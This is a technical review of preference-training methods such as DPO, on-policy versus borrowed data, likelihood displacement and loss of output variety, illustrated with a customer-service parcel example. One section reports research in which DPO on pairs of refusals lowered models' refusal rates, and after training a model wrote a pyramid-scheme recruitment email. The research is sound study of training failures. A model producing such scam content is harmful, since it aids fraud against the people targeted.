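
Training toward the best candidate on the system's own list scored higher in both versions, by 0.3 points in one and 1.2 in the other. Bold updating may have done worse partly because it learned from fewer sentences, since the system could produce the reference for only 1,296 of the 5,000 in one version and 1,601 in the other. But hybrid updating used every sentence and still scored no higher than 33.6 when phrases could swap.

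Liang and colleagues blamed the hidden step of matching French phrases to English ones. The system could reach the right English sentence through a nonsensical match. In one example, it paired a French apostrophe with the English word "a". Training towards the reference reinforced such matches. On the training sentences, bold updating scored about 80 and local updating about 40, so a lot of what bold updating learned did not carry over to new text.

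Yu, Huang and colleagues (2013) disputed this explanation in *Max-Violation Perceptron and Forced Decoding for Scalable MT Training*. The system kept only a limited number of partial translations during its search, so it could discard the beginning of the reference even when the complete reference would have scored higher than anything it kept. In that case the weights already favoured the reference, and updating towards it corrected nothing. With 30 partial translations kept at each stage, more than half of the bold updates were of this kind. When Yu and colleagues instead updated at the point where the search had gone most wrong, training towards the exact reference beat local updating. It also beat the standard tuning method of the time by up to 2.3 BLEU points on development data and 2.0 on test data.

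Still, their human targets were limited to references that the system could produce. In their smaller Chinese-English dataset, these covered 21% of the sentences and the opening parts of some others. They note that such references tend to be more literal and of higher quality.

The precedent supports the argument for C only in part. A language model can compute the probability of the manager's reply one token at a time, so it needs neither a phrase match nor a search. But training on a good reply can still teach the model a bad habit. Suppose the manager looked up the parcel before writing that it was at the Leeds depot. A model without access to the tracking system would learn from this reply to name depots without looking anything up. C contains no such hidden information, because the model wrote it from the customer's message alone. The model's own replies can still be untrustworthy, though,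 as B is when it names a delivery date without looking anything up.

### Feedback on replies the model would send

Preference data from other sources may not correct the mistakes the model makes. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that the DPO loss depends only on the outputs in the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains only two replies by the manager, one marked as better. A policy that gives the customer reply A 60% of the time can fit that pair as well as a policy that gives reply B 60% of the time. A pair that ranks reply C above A does affect how often customers get A. In practice, training on a pair can also affect outputs outside it. When Kim and colleagues took a single training step on one pair, an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely.

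*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an influential early comparison of training methods, seems at first to contradict the argument for likely alternatives. In its experiments on simple choice problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale language models, sampling from the model during training helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. When they were already likely, fine-tuning on good answers from a fixed dataset could be enough.

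The two ideas are compatible, because repeated sampling can change a model a lot in small steps. Suppose a trainer always picks the best of four random samples, and training makes the model's output probabilities match those picks. If C is the best reply and starts with a probability of 15%, it appears among four samples 48% of the time, so its probability rises to 48% after one round and 93% after two. If the best reply starts at only 0.1%, its probability rises to 0.4%, 1.6%, 6%, 23% and 64% over five rounds. Each round trains the model on replies it could already give, but the final policy is very different from the first. By the same account, a model that already gives C a probability of 15% may need little more than fine-tuning on C.

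### Own pairs against borrowed pairs

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources of preference data most directly, in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They ran DPO on three models, using pairs of either each model's own outputs or outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The same automatic judge, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair. They then measured how often each trained model's replies beat a set of reference replies on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusting for length. The table gives these win rates in per cent.

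| Training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Borrowed pairs | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own pairs | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Borrowed pairs, then borrowed again | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Borrowed pairs, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own pairs as from borrowed ones, and reached 44.5% after two rounds on its own pairs. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from borrowed pairs as from its own. But after one round on borrowed pairs, a second added only 3.0 points, while a round on its own pairs added 12.5. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own pairs, whether in the first round or after a round on borrowed ones.

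Sun and colleagues explain this by describing two stages of training. At first a model needs varied examples, which a dataset drawn from other models supplies. Later it needs high-quality examples close to its own output. The models' starting points fit this explanation, since the Llama-3 model was a finished chat assistant that had already been through preference training, while the Zephyr model had only had supervised fine-tuning. A simpler explanation is that a model's own outputs are useful once enough of them are good. Under either explanation, if trainers often press "none of these", the model probably needs better examples from elsewhere before a developer relies on alternative-choice feedback.

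These win rates depend on two automatic judges, one that labelled the pairs and one that compared the replies. They also come from pairs of complete outputs, not from clicks on alternatives to a bad answer. In the coactive experiment by Tucker and colleagues, a stronger model's drafts were the better training data, which agrees with the Zephyr result.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) provide more recent evidence in *CROCO*. They had models with 3 and 9 billion parameters write 64 replies to each of 20,000 prompts in each of seven European languages, and scored the replies with a reward model. They trained on these replies both by fine-tuning on the best reply alone and by running DPO on pairs of the best reply and a poor one, which scored about two standard deviations below the average.

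On standard language tests, fine-tuning on the best reply alone lowered the smaller model's scores by 3.0 to 10.6 points, depending on the language and on whether it was trained on one language or all seven. DPO changed its scores by no more than 0.6 points either way. The larger model's scores changed by −2.7 to +5.0 points with fine-tuning and by −1.3 to +3.6 with DPO. In open-ended conversation, the DPO-trained versions beat the originals in every language under one judge model, with win rates of 54% to 66%. Under a second judge, the margins were smaller, and the smaller DPO-trained model did slightly worse than the original in Danish and English.

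These results suggest storing the click as "C beats A" instead of as a demonstration of C. But the fine-tuning runs used a learning rate 40 times that of the DPO runs. Chen and colleagues found that a high learning rate makes fine-tuning forget more, so some of the difference may come from the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues report that replies from other models reduced the benefit of DPO, which supports using the model's own replies. However, sampling new replies during training did not improve on the fixed set, so the advantage of fresh samples in the forgetting experiments may not extend to every kind of preference training.

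### How good the chosen answer is

An alternative can be easy to learn and still not be worth learning. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected outputs come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

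If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, leaving $\pi_w$. DPO then teaches the model to imitate the preferred outputs, as in the best-of-four example. A smaller $\beta$ makes the effect more extreme. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is raised to the tenth power, so a single round on the best-of-four picks would in theory make C almost certain.

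In experiments by Pan and colleagues, improving the preferred answers helped consistently, even when the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers stayed the same. Improving only the rejected answers made little difference. These results are consistent with the formula's emphasis on the preferred output. The rejected answer still matters in some cases, since DPO provides little training signal when the two replies are nearly identical. But the results are a reason to consider the manager's reply. If it is much better than C, its quality may outweigh the drawback of being less likely under the model.

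Kim and colleagues tested whether a model's own best samples could replace preferred answers from elsewhere. Using an 8-billion-parameter model and the UltraFeedback pairs, they replaced each preferred answer with the best of several samples from the model, as scored by a reward model. The model trained on the new pairs won 52.7% of comparisons with the model trained on the original pairs. A second round, using samples from the improved model, produced a model that won 52.1% of comparisons against the first-round model and 58.6% against the original.

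These gains are modest, and the three figures don't fit together well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 52.7% and then 52.1% would imply about 54.8% overall, not 58.6%, so the figures may understate the effect of the separate rounds or overstate the effect of the whole procedure. The reward model also chose the new answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using the model's own answers from the effect of using good ones.

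### Likely, self-generated and good

The measured benefits of on-policy data may arise because the data is likely under the current model, or because it is good, rather than because the model wrote it. The parcel replies show how text can have some of these properties without the others.

| Possible target | Likely under the current model | Written by the model | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the unfounded promise | Yes | Yes | No |
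| C, sampled today | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C, sampled from a much older version | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| The manager's reply, in everyday phrases | Fairly | No | Yes |
| The manager's reply, full of in-house terms | No | No | Yes |

One recent result suggests that a model can find text likely even when another model wrote it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on solutions written by a third, Qwen3-32B. Forgetting was much less broad in a smaller model from the same Qwen3 family than in one from Google's Gemma family, and the smaller Qwen model even outperformed the models trained with reinforcement learning on one difficult science benchmark. The researchers attribute this to the closer match between the Qwen models. However, the two fine-tuned models also differed in their earlier training, since the Gemma model had already had instruction training and the Qwen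 model had not.

Prospect theory, the psychological account behind KTO, gives another reason to doubt that the model must write its own training data. It holds that people judge a system by their impression of what it is likely to do, and that this impression distorts the true probabilities. On this account, fresh samples help because they are close to what people expect of the current model, whereas an old dataset is full of outputs the model would now rarely produce. If so, a developer could get much the same benefit from any dataset by keeping only the outputs that the current model is reasonably likely to produce. The token-masking experiment is consistent with this, since it kept the borrowed text and ignored only the words that conflicted with the model's confident predictions.

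The developer therefore doesn't have to choose between C and the manager's reply based on who wrote them. Before training, the model can compute the probability of each token in the manager's reply, which shows whether the reply is unlikely throughout or only at a few words. If the reply is unlikely mostly because its phrasing is unfamiliar, the model could rewrite it in its own words, and the manager could check that the meaning is the same.

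## When the preferred and rejected outputs are too similar

A preferred reply can be good, and likely under the model, but still too similar to the rejected reply to pair well with it. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one in the same update. If the two are similar enough, lowering the probability of reply A, which blames the courier, can also lower the probability of the reply the trainer chose.

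### Two outcomes with the same loss

DPO measures only how much the preferred reply gains on the rejected one. Suppose the trainer prefers C, which explains how to trace the parcel, to A. Training could end in either of these ways:

| Policy | A: blames courier | B: unfounded promise | C: explains tracing | D: refund policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
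| C gains | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| C and A both lose | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

A starts four times as likely as C, and in both outcomes the two end up equally likely. The DPO loss therefore falls from 0.693 to 0.626 in both, with $\beta$ at 0.1. But in the last row, three in four customers get a promise the shop can't keep.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The loss falls during training, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred outputs. They call the displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The customer is no worse off if C loses probability to another reply that explains tracing in different words, but the training has backfired if C loses it to B. In mathematics, almost any displacement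 is catastrophic because few answers are correct.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers towards zero. In the Pythia experiment by Mouiche and Bahi, preferred answers lost 11.9 in log-probability and rejected answers lost 26.4, so the margin between them still grew.

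*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two nearly identical answers. The question is how long a printer that prints 17 pages a minute needs to print 200 pages. Both answers divide 200 by 17 and round the result to 12 minutes, and a reward model scored them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. This widened the gap between them from 29.1 to 321.7 but made a correct answer far less likely.

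### How a shared representation causes the fall

This could not have happened in the earlier calculation, where each parcel reply had its own logit and preferring C to A always made C more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred answer also becomes more likely when answers are one token long and training changes only the model's final layer. They therefore argue that the squeezing effect cannot fully explain displacement, because the upward push on the preferred answer offsets it.

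In a full model, the network first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $z$ has its own list, its unembedding $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training on a preference pair changes $h$ as well, and every token's logit depends on $h$. If only $h$ moves, each logit changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

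A token gains if its unembedding points the same way as the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens.

Suppose the unembedding is a single number for how negative a word is: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". The model gives "No" a probability of 0.80, "Never" 0.15 and "Yes" 0.05, partly because of other features that stay fixed. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, towards less negative words. A step of −1 changes the logit of "Never" by −3, of "No" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. The new probabilities are 0.22 for "No", 0.02 for "Never" and 0.76 for "Yes". The DPO loss has improved, because "No" is now 14.5 times as likely as "Never", up from 5.3, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

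Real training also adjusts the unembeddings, and this adjustment always favours the preferred token, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Kim and colleagues found that a one-step update also raised the probability of a paraphrase of the preferred answer but barely affected an unrelated answer. They think such spillover between similar answers may lead to displacement.

Other training pairs can further lower the preferred output's probability. If a trainer prefers an apology for one customer and rejects the same apology for another, training on the second pair counteracts training on the first. Razin and colleagues show that this can happen even when the pairs do not contradict each other.

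### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement, which the model had to answer with one token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

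| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |
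| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to variants of the preferred word, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with a different or opposite meaning.

The harmful shifts were often brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average after five steps of preferring "No" to "Never". By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers in any run, and a lower-case "no" had gained 90 points. In Gemma-2B, "No" itself ended 84 points above its starting probability, so the fall shown in the table was temporary. These tests show that displacement doesn't require large datasets or long outputs, since it can happen with one prompt and one-token answers, but they are weaker evidence that a model stays wrong as training continues.

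The geometry also explains the direction of the shift better than its size. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" measures only 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. This pair's update points least towards the preferred word of the six, yet the pair's largest fall was the smallest in the table.

### Measuring how close two replies are

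For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings the model computes as it predicts each token of the preferred reply, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected reply. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how strongly the two replies overlap inside the model, and the second subtracts the preferred reply's overlap with itself. A higher score means more similar replies and, according to the theory, a larger fall. The score is zero if the two sums are identical, but it is $\lVert H_w \rVert^2$ if $H_l$ points the same way as $H_w$ and is twice as long. Long rejected replies therefore tend to score high, so the researchers also use a version that averages over tokens instead of summing.

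The theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient. To simplify the score, the researchers set every coefficient to one, because on average more than 69% were positive. To test the score, they used it to sort pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the preferred replies fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, that probability rose.

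Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict when preferred replies would lose probability. They gained probability in almost every group, however few edits separated the pairs. Two refusals in different words can be closer in the model's internal representations than two sentences that differ only in "can" and "cannot". A developer who removes near-duplicates by comparing their spelling may therefore miss the pairs that cause the loss.

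### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The strongest evidence of lasting harm comes from an experiment on unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, and sampled two replies to each from the model being trained. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, used an automatic judge, PairRM, to break ties, and ran DPO on about 370 prompts.

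After training, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8% of the training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. For example, Llama had refused in both of its original replies to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals. DPO was therefore training the models to prefer one refusal over another, much like the earlier case of "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of two non-refusals did similar damage.

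Both replies in the refusal experiment came from the model's own samples, as they do in alternative-choice feedback, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement. But in alternative-choice feedback, the trainer opens the list because A has a fault and will usually pick a reply without it, while most pairs in the experiment had no such difference. The researchers also used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in their one-token tests, so a lower rate might have done less harm. They don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

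### Dropping pairs, or softening the penalty

Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with only the 5% of pairs that had the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates no longer fell, and keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well. When they kept more than 15%, refusal rates fell again. Keeping 5% of the 370 pairs left only about 18, so the models also trained far less, which may explain part of the benefit.

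The researchers also tried keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The extra term always pushes up the probability of the preferred reply, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Adding the term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more, even with the $\lambda$ that gave the most refusals on the training prompts.

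The ranking was reversed when the methods were compared by the probability of the preferred replies. The average log-probability of those replies rose by 28.6 in Llama and 20.2 in Gemma with the supervised term, but fell by 27.7 and 45.7 with filtering. A particular refusal can become less likely while refusals as a group become more likely, so a developer should read samples from the trained model as well as tracking the probability of the preferred replies.

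Filtering out similar pairs is less useful if the filter measures the wrong kind of similarity. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dropped every UltraFeedback pair whose two log-probabilities under the reference model differed by 3 or less. Across four models, this changed length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by only about 0.3 points in either direction. The rule removes pairs of replies that are about equally likely, but such replies need not resemble each other. It would discard every possible pair from the four parcel replies, because even the log-probabilities of A and D, which are furthest apart, differ by only 2.5.

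The researchers then trained on the discarded pairs with a method called ComPO. It tries many small random changes to the model's output layer, checks which ones make the preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less probable, and adjusts the model in that direction. This raised the win rates of the models trained without those pairs by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, three of the models improved slightly and one fell from 14.2% to 10.5%. Pairs with similar probabilities can evidently still contain useful information.

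A developer can also reduce the penalty when the rejected reply is nearly as good as the preferred one. Lan and colleagues multiply the rejected reply's term in the DPO loss by the difference in reward. For the two printer answers, that difference is 0.04, so the penalty has 4% of its original weight. After training, the preferred answer's log-probability was −10.4, slightly higher than at the start. The method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of one 7-billion-parameter model to 30.6%, compared with 18.2% for DPO. However, it needs a numerical reward for each reply, which a click doesn't provide.

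Weakening every penalty on the same schedule seems to help much less. Mouiche and Bahi tested DPO-Shift, which does this, and the log-probability of the preferred answers still fell by 10.6, nearly as much as with standard DPO. Their own gate prevented the fall. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also links displacement to similar completions, but reformulates training as two nested optimisation problems.

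### The argument for small differences

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that preferred and rejected answers should differ as little as possible. When two replies differ in length, tone and layout as well as accuracy, training may reinforce the wrong difference, because the preference doesn't show which one mattered. A pair that differs only in a corrected fact gives the model little else to learn.

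To create such pairs, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, to improve each answer with minimal changes. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three and mostly kept the original outline. The researchers compared these pairs with three other kinds, including pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answer from scratch.

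They trained on each set with DPO, with fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, and with new losses of their own. One of these, APO-zero, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_l)\big)$$

where $g$ is again the gain in log-probability since training began. Unlike DPO, this loss treats the two replies separately, so a fall in the preferred reply always makes the loss worse. The table shows the largest gain in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Overlap is the share of all the tokens in a pair that appear in both answers.

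| Source of the pair | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero | Fine-tuning on preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and a minimal revision | 43% | 0.55, 5.05 | 7.65, 5.95 | 0.65, 2.70 |
| Two of the model's own answers | 39% | 4.00, 5.20 | 4.65, 5.35 | 0.65, 4.20 |
| Model's answer and a stronger model's | 24% | −5.00, −3.10 | −1.70, −4.85 | 2.45, 5.05 |
| Two other models' answers | 18% | 1.10, 4.30 | 0.80, 4.65 | −1.95, 2.85 |

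The same stronger model wrote the preferred answers in the first and third rows, so its ability cannot explain the difference between them. With DPO, training on the minimal revisions improved the model, while training on the fresh answers made it worse. This is good evidence that similarity can be useful. But minimal revisions beat the model's own pairs only with APO-zero, a loss designed to keep the preferred answer from becoming less likely. The figures also overstate typical performance, because each is the best of 18 versions saved during training. The DPO result for minimal revisions also varied widely between the two versions of the benchmark.

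The last column is the closest test of training on the chosen alternative alone. Without a rejected answer, training does not directly lower the probability of the preferred one. But for pairs of the model's own answers, this method gave smaller gains than DPO on both versions. It beat DPO on both only when a stronger model had written the preferred answer from scratch. Keeping the rejected answer therefore seems to help with the pairs most like those a trainer's click would produce.

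These results are compatible with the refusal experiment because they came from a different kind of similar pair. A minimal revision keeps most of the text and corrects something that matters, whereas two refusals may share few words, but one is often preferred for no important reason. A pair with only a small difference can still teach the model something precise if that difference contains the reason for the preference.

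### Near-duplicates on the trainer's list

If the trainer rejects "sorry for the delay" and picks "sorry about the delay" from the list, the resulting pair teaches the model nothing useful and could harm it. DPO would keep widening the gap in probability between two equally good apologies, and might make both less likely. If the system already groups near-duplicates on the list, the developer can use those groups to leave out any pair whose replies are in the same group.

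Displacement depends on how similar the preferred output is to the rejected one, so there is no need to avoid alternatives just because the model is likely to produce them. C is fairly likely but takes a different approach from A. A reply that blames "our esteemed logistics partner" would be very unlikely, but it makes the same excuse as A. Beam search tends to return outputs that are both likely and similar to each other. Repeated sampling helps only if the model produces more than one kind of answer, and the models in the refusal experiment mostly did not.

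The developer can compute the CHES score of each pair before training, with one pass of the model over the data. In the refusal experiment, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so the length-adjusted score seems to reflect differences in meaning. Razin and colleagues had not tested whether filtering by it improves general instruction following. When C and A score as too similar, the developer can add the supervised term or, if the trainer has marked C as good enough to send, fine-tune on C alone. The same click also ranks C above B and D, and C may differ more from either of those, but training on those pairs doesn't directly lower the probability of A.

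## What the model's own alternatives cannot supply

A trainer can choose only from the replies on the list. Suppose a customer has already traced the parcel and knows it is lost. The best reply offers a replacement, but the model offers one only once in a hundred tries. The trainer will probably never see that reply and will have to choose among replies that don't help.

### How many samples it takes

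If good answers have a total probability of $p$, each independent sample misses them with probability $1-p$. The probability that a list of $k$ samples contains at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Probability of a good answer | In 5 samples | In 64 samples | Samples needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 56% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 47% | 69 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 6,932 |

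Listing the $k$ most likely outputs avoids this randomness. In the earlier parcel example, C is the third most likely reply, so a list of the top three always includes it. But the method can miss good answers every time. Suppose the model can word the offer of a replacement in 100 ways, each with probability 0.001. Their combined probability is 10%, so five samples include at least one offer 41% of the time. But if five stock apologies are each more likely than any single wording of the offer, the top five never include an offer.

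The most likely text is often not the best. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range and that raising the sampling temperature adds more incoherence than novelty.

Longer lists take more time to read. A trainer reading 250 words a minute would need about 26 minutes to read 64 replies of 100 words each. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) proposes sampling many replies, using a program to select a few, perhaps two, for quality and variety, and having people label only those. This saves the trainer time, but the program may discard the one reply the trainer would have wanted, particularly if it favours replies that resemble the rest of the sample.

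### When every option is bad

If every answer on the list is bad, fine-tuning on the best one teaches the model to imitate a bad answer. A preference pair can still be useful, because DPO trains on the difference between the two answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of answers from weaker models. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

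A simpler test measured an answer's quality by its number of bold headings. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote 5.9 headings on average before training and 4.4 after fine-tuning on answers with three. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, and almost every word was a heading. With the preferences reversed, it wrote 1.1. So the model can learn whether more or fewer headings are better without learning how many to write. Similarly, a trainer who keeps picking the more apologetic of two curt replies might end up with a model that apologizes too much.

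In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an early stage of the Tülu 3 model, to prefer answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to those from one with 1.5 billion. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which came from much stronger models with GPT-4o judging the answers, gave 63.0. The larger Qwen model scored 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT before this training. When the preferred answers came from the smaller Qwen model, which scored 45.8, the average still rose to 59.3.

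These answers came from other models. When the researchers instead paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers with worse ones from a smaller Llama, DPO raised the larger model's average score by only 0.4 points.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier, whose accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Training pushes the classifier towards a better teacher and away from a worse one. Errors that both teachers share cancel out, and what remains points partly in the correct direction, even if both teachers are weak. Training can still do harm if the classifier already has a fault that is stronger in the better teacher than in the worse one. They prove that this is rare among pairs of teachers when there are many dimensions, but two replies from the model being trained may well share its faults.

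In *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), Yao, Ding and colleagues trained a model on pairs of its own wrong answers. They sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B, discarded the correct ones and had GPT-4o score the rest. They kept the pairs with the largest score gaps and ran DPO on 4,000 of them. The table compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy it reached after training on pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

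| Training on the model's own answers | Factual puzzles | Common sense | Shortest path in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 66.9% | 14.2% |
| Less wrong preferred to more wrong | 58.4% | 68.1% | 29.2% |
| Right preferred to wrong | 80.5% | 69.2% | 15.3% |

Accuracy on the network problems doubled, although the model never trained on a correct path. On the factual puzzles, wrong answers helped far less than right ones. Each task had only about 40 to 60 test questions, and accuracy barely changed on two related but unfamiliar tasks. The preferences came from a model rather than from people.

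Choosing the better of two bad replies can make the best reply rarer, as the parcel example shows. Suppose the list omits C, the best reply, and the trainer prefers A, which blames the courier, to B, the unfounded promise. After one update of the same size as in the earlier table, the probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.86, while B falls from 0.20 to 0.04 and C from 0.15 to 0.08. The average reward still rises, from 0.93 to 1.03, because fewer customers get a false promise. A real model might also learn from the pair to avoid unfounded promises in general, which would favour C.

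Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred answer matters more than the gap between the two answers. They also trained the same Tülu model on pairs with poor preferred answers and a small gap. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still rose from 12.7% to 21.3%, but its score for following instructions fell by 2 points. So if a trainer presses "none of these" but can still say which reply is least bad, the developer can reasonably keep that judgement as a preference pair.

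### Lists that grow more alike

Training on choices also changes which alternatives the model produces later. In the earlier best-of-four calculation, C rose from 15% to 93% in two rounds. At that rate, 73% of lists of four new samples would contain only C. This does no harm while C is the right answer, but if the shop changes its policy, the trainer will usually have nothing else to pick.

By 2023, preference training was known to reduce the variety of a model's outputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers found no meaningful difference on a measure of how often the summaries contradicted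 one another, or in initial tests on instruction following, where the answers were longer and the measures may have worked less well.

One might expect a stronger KL penalty to preserve variety, but Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced variety further. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* blames the penalty itself, which combines two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

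Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which is high when its outputs are varied. Keeping the divergence small encourages variety through the first term, but the second term favours outputs that were already likely under the reference model. The proposed method gives each term its own weight. Models trained this way produced more varied text and were more accurate on difficult problems when allowed repeated attempts.

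Preference training can reduce the variety of a model's outputs so much that a trainer has no real alternatives to choose from. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions. For 40% to 79% of the questions, all the answers sampled after preference training meant the same thing. Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and that DPO reduced it.

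Human taste may add to the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward people give as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer received a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model measured typicality. Some of this may not be bias, since familiar phrasing can make an equally correct answer easier to use.

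Substituting this reward into the ideal solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent on the reference model is 2, so training changes the odds between two equally useful replies from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. Alternative-choice feedback may favour typical text twice, because the system lists likely replies and the trainer then tends to choose the most familiar of them.

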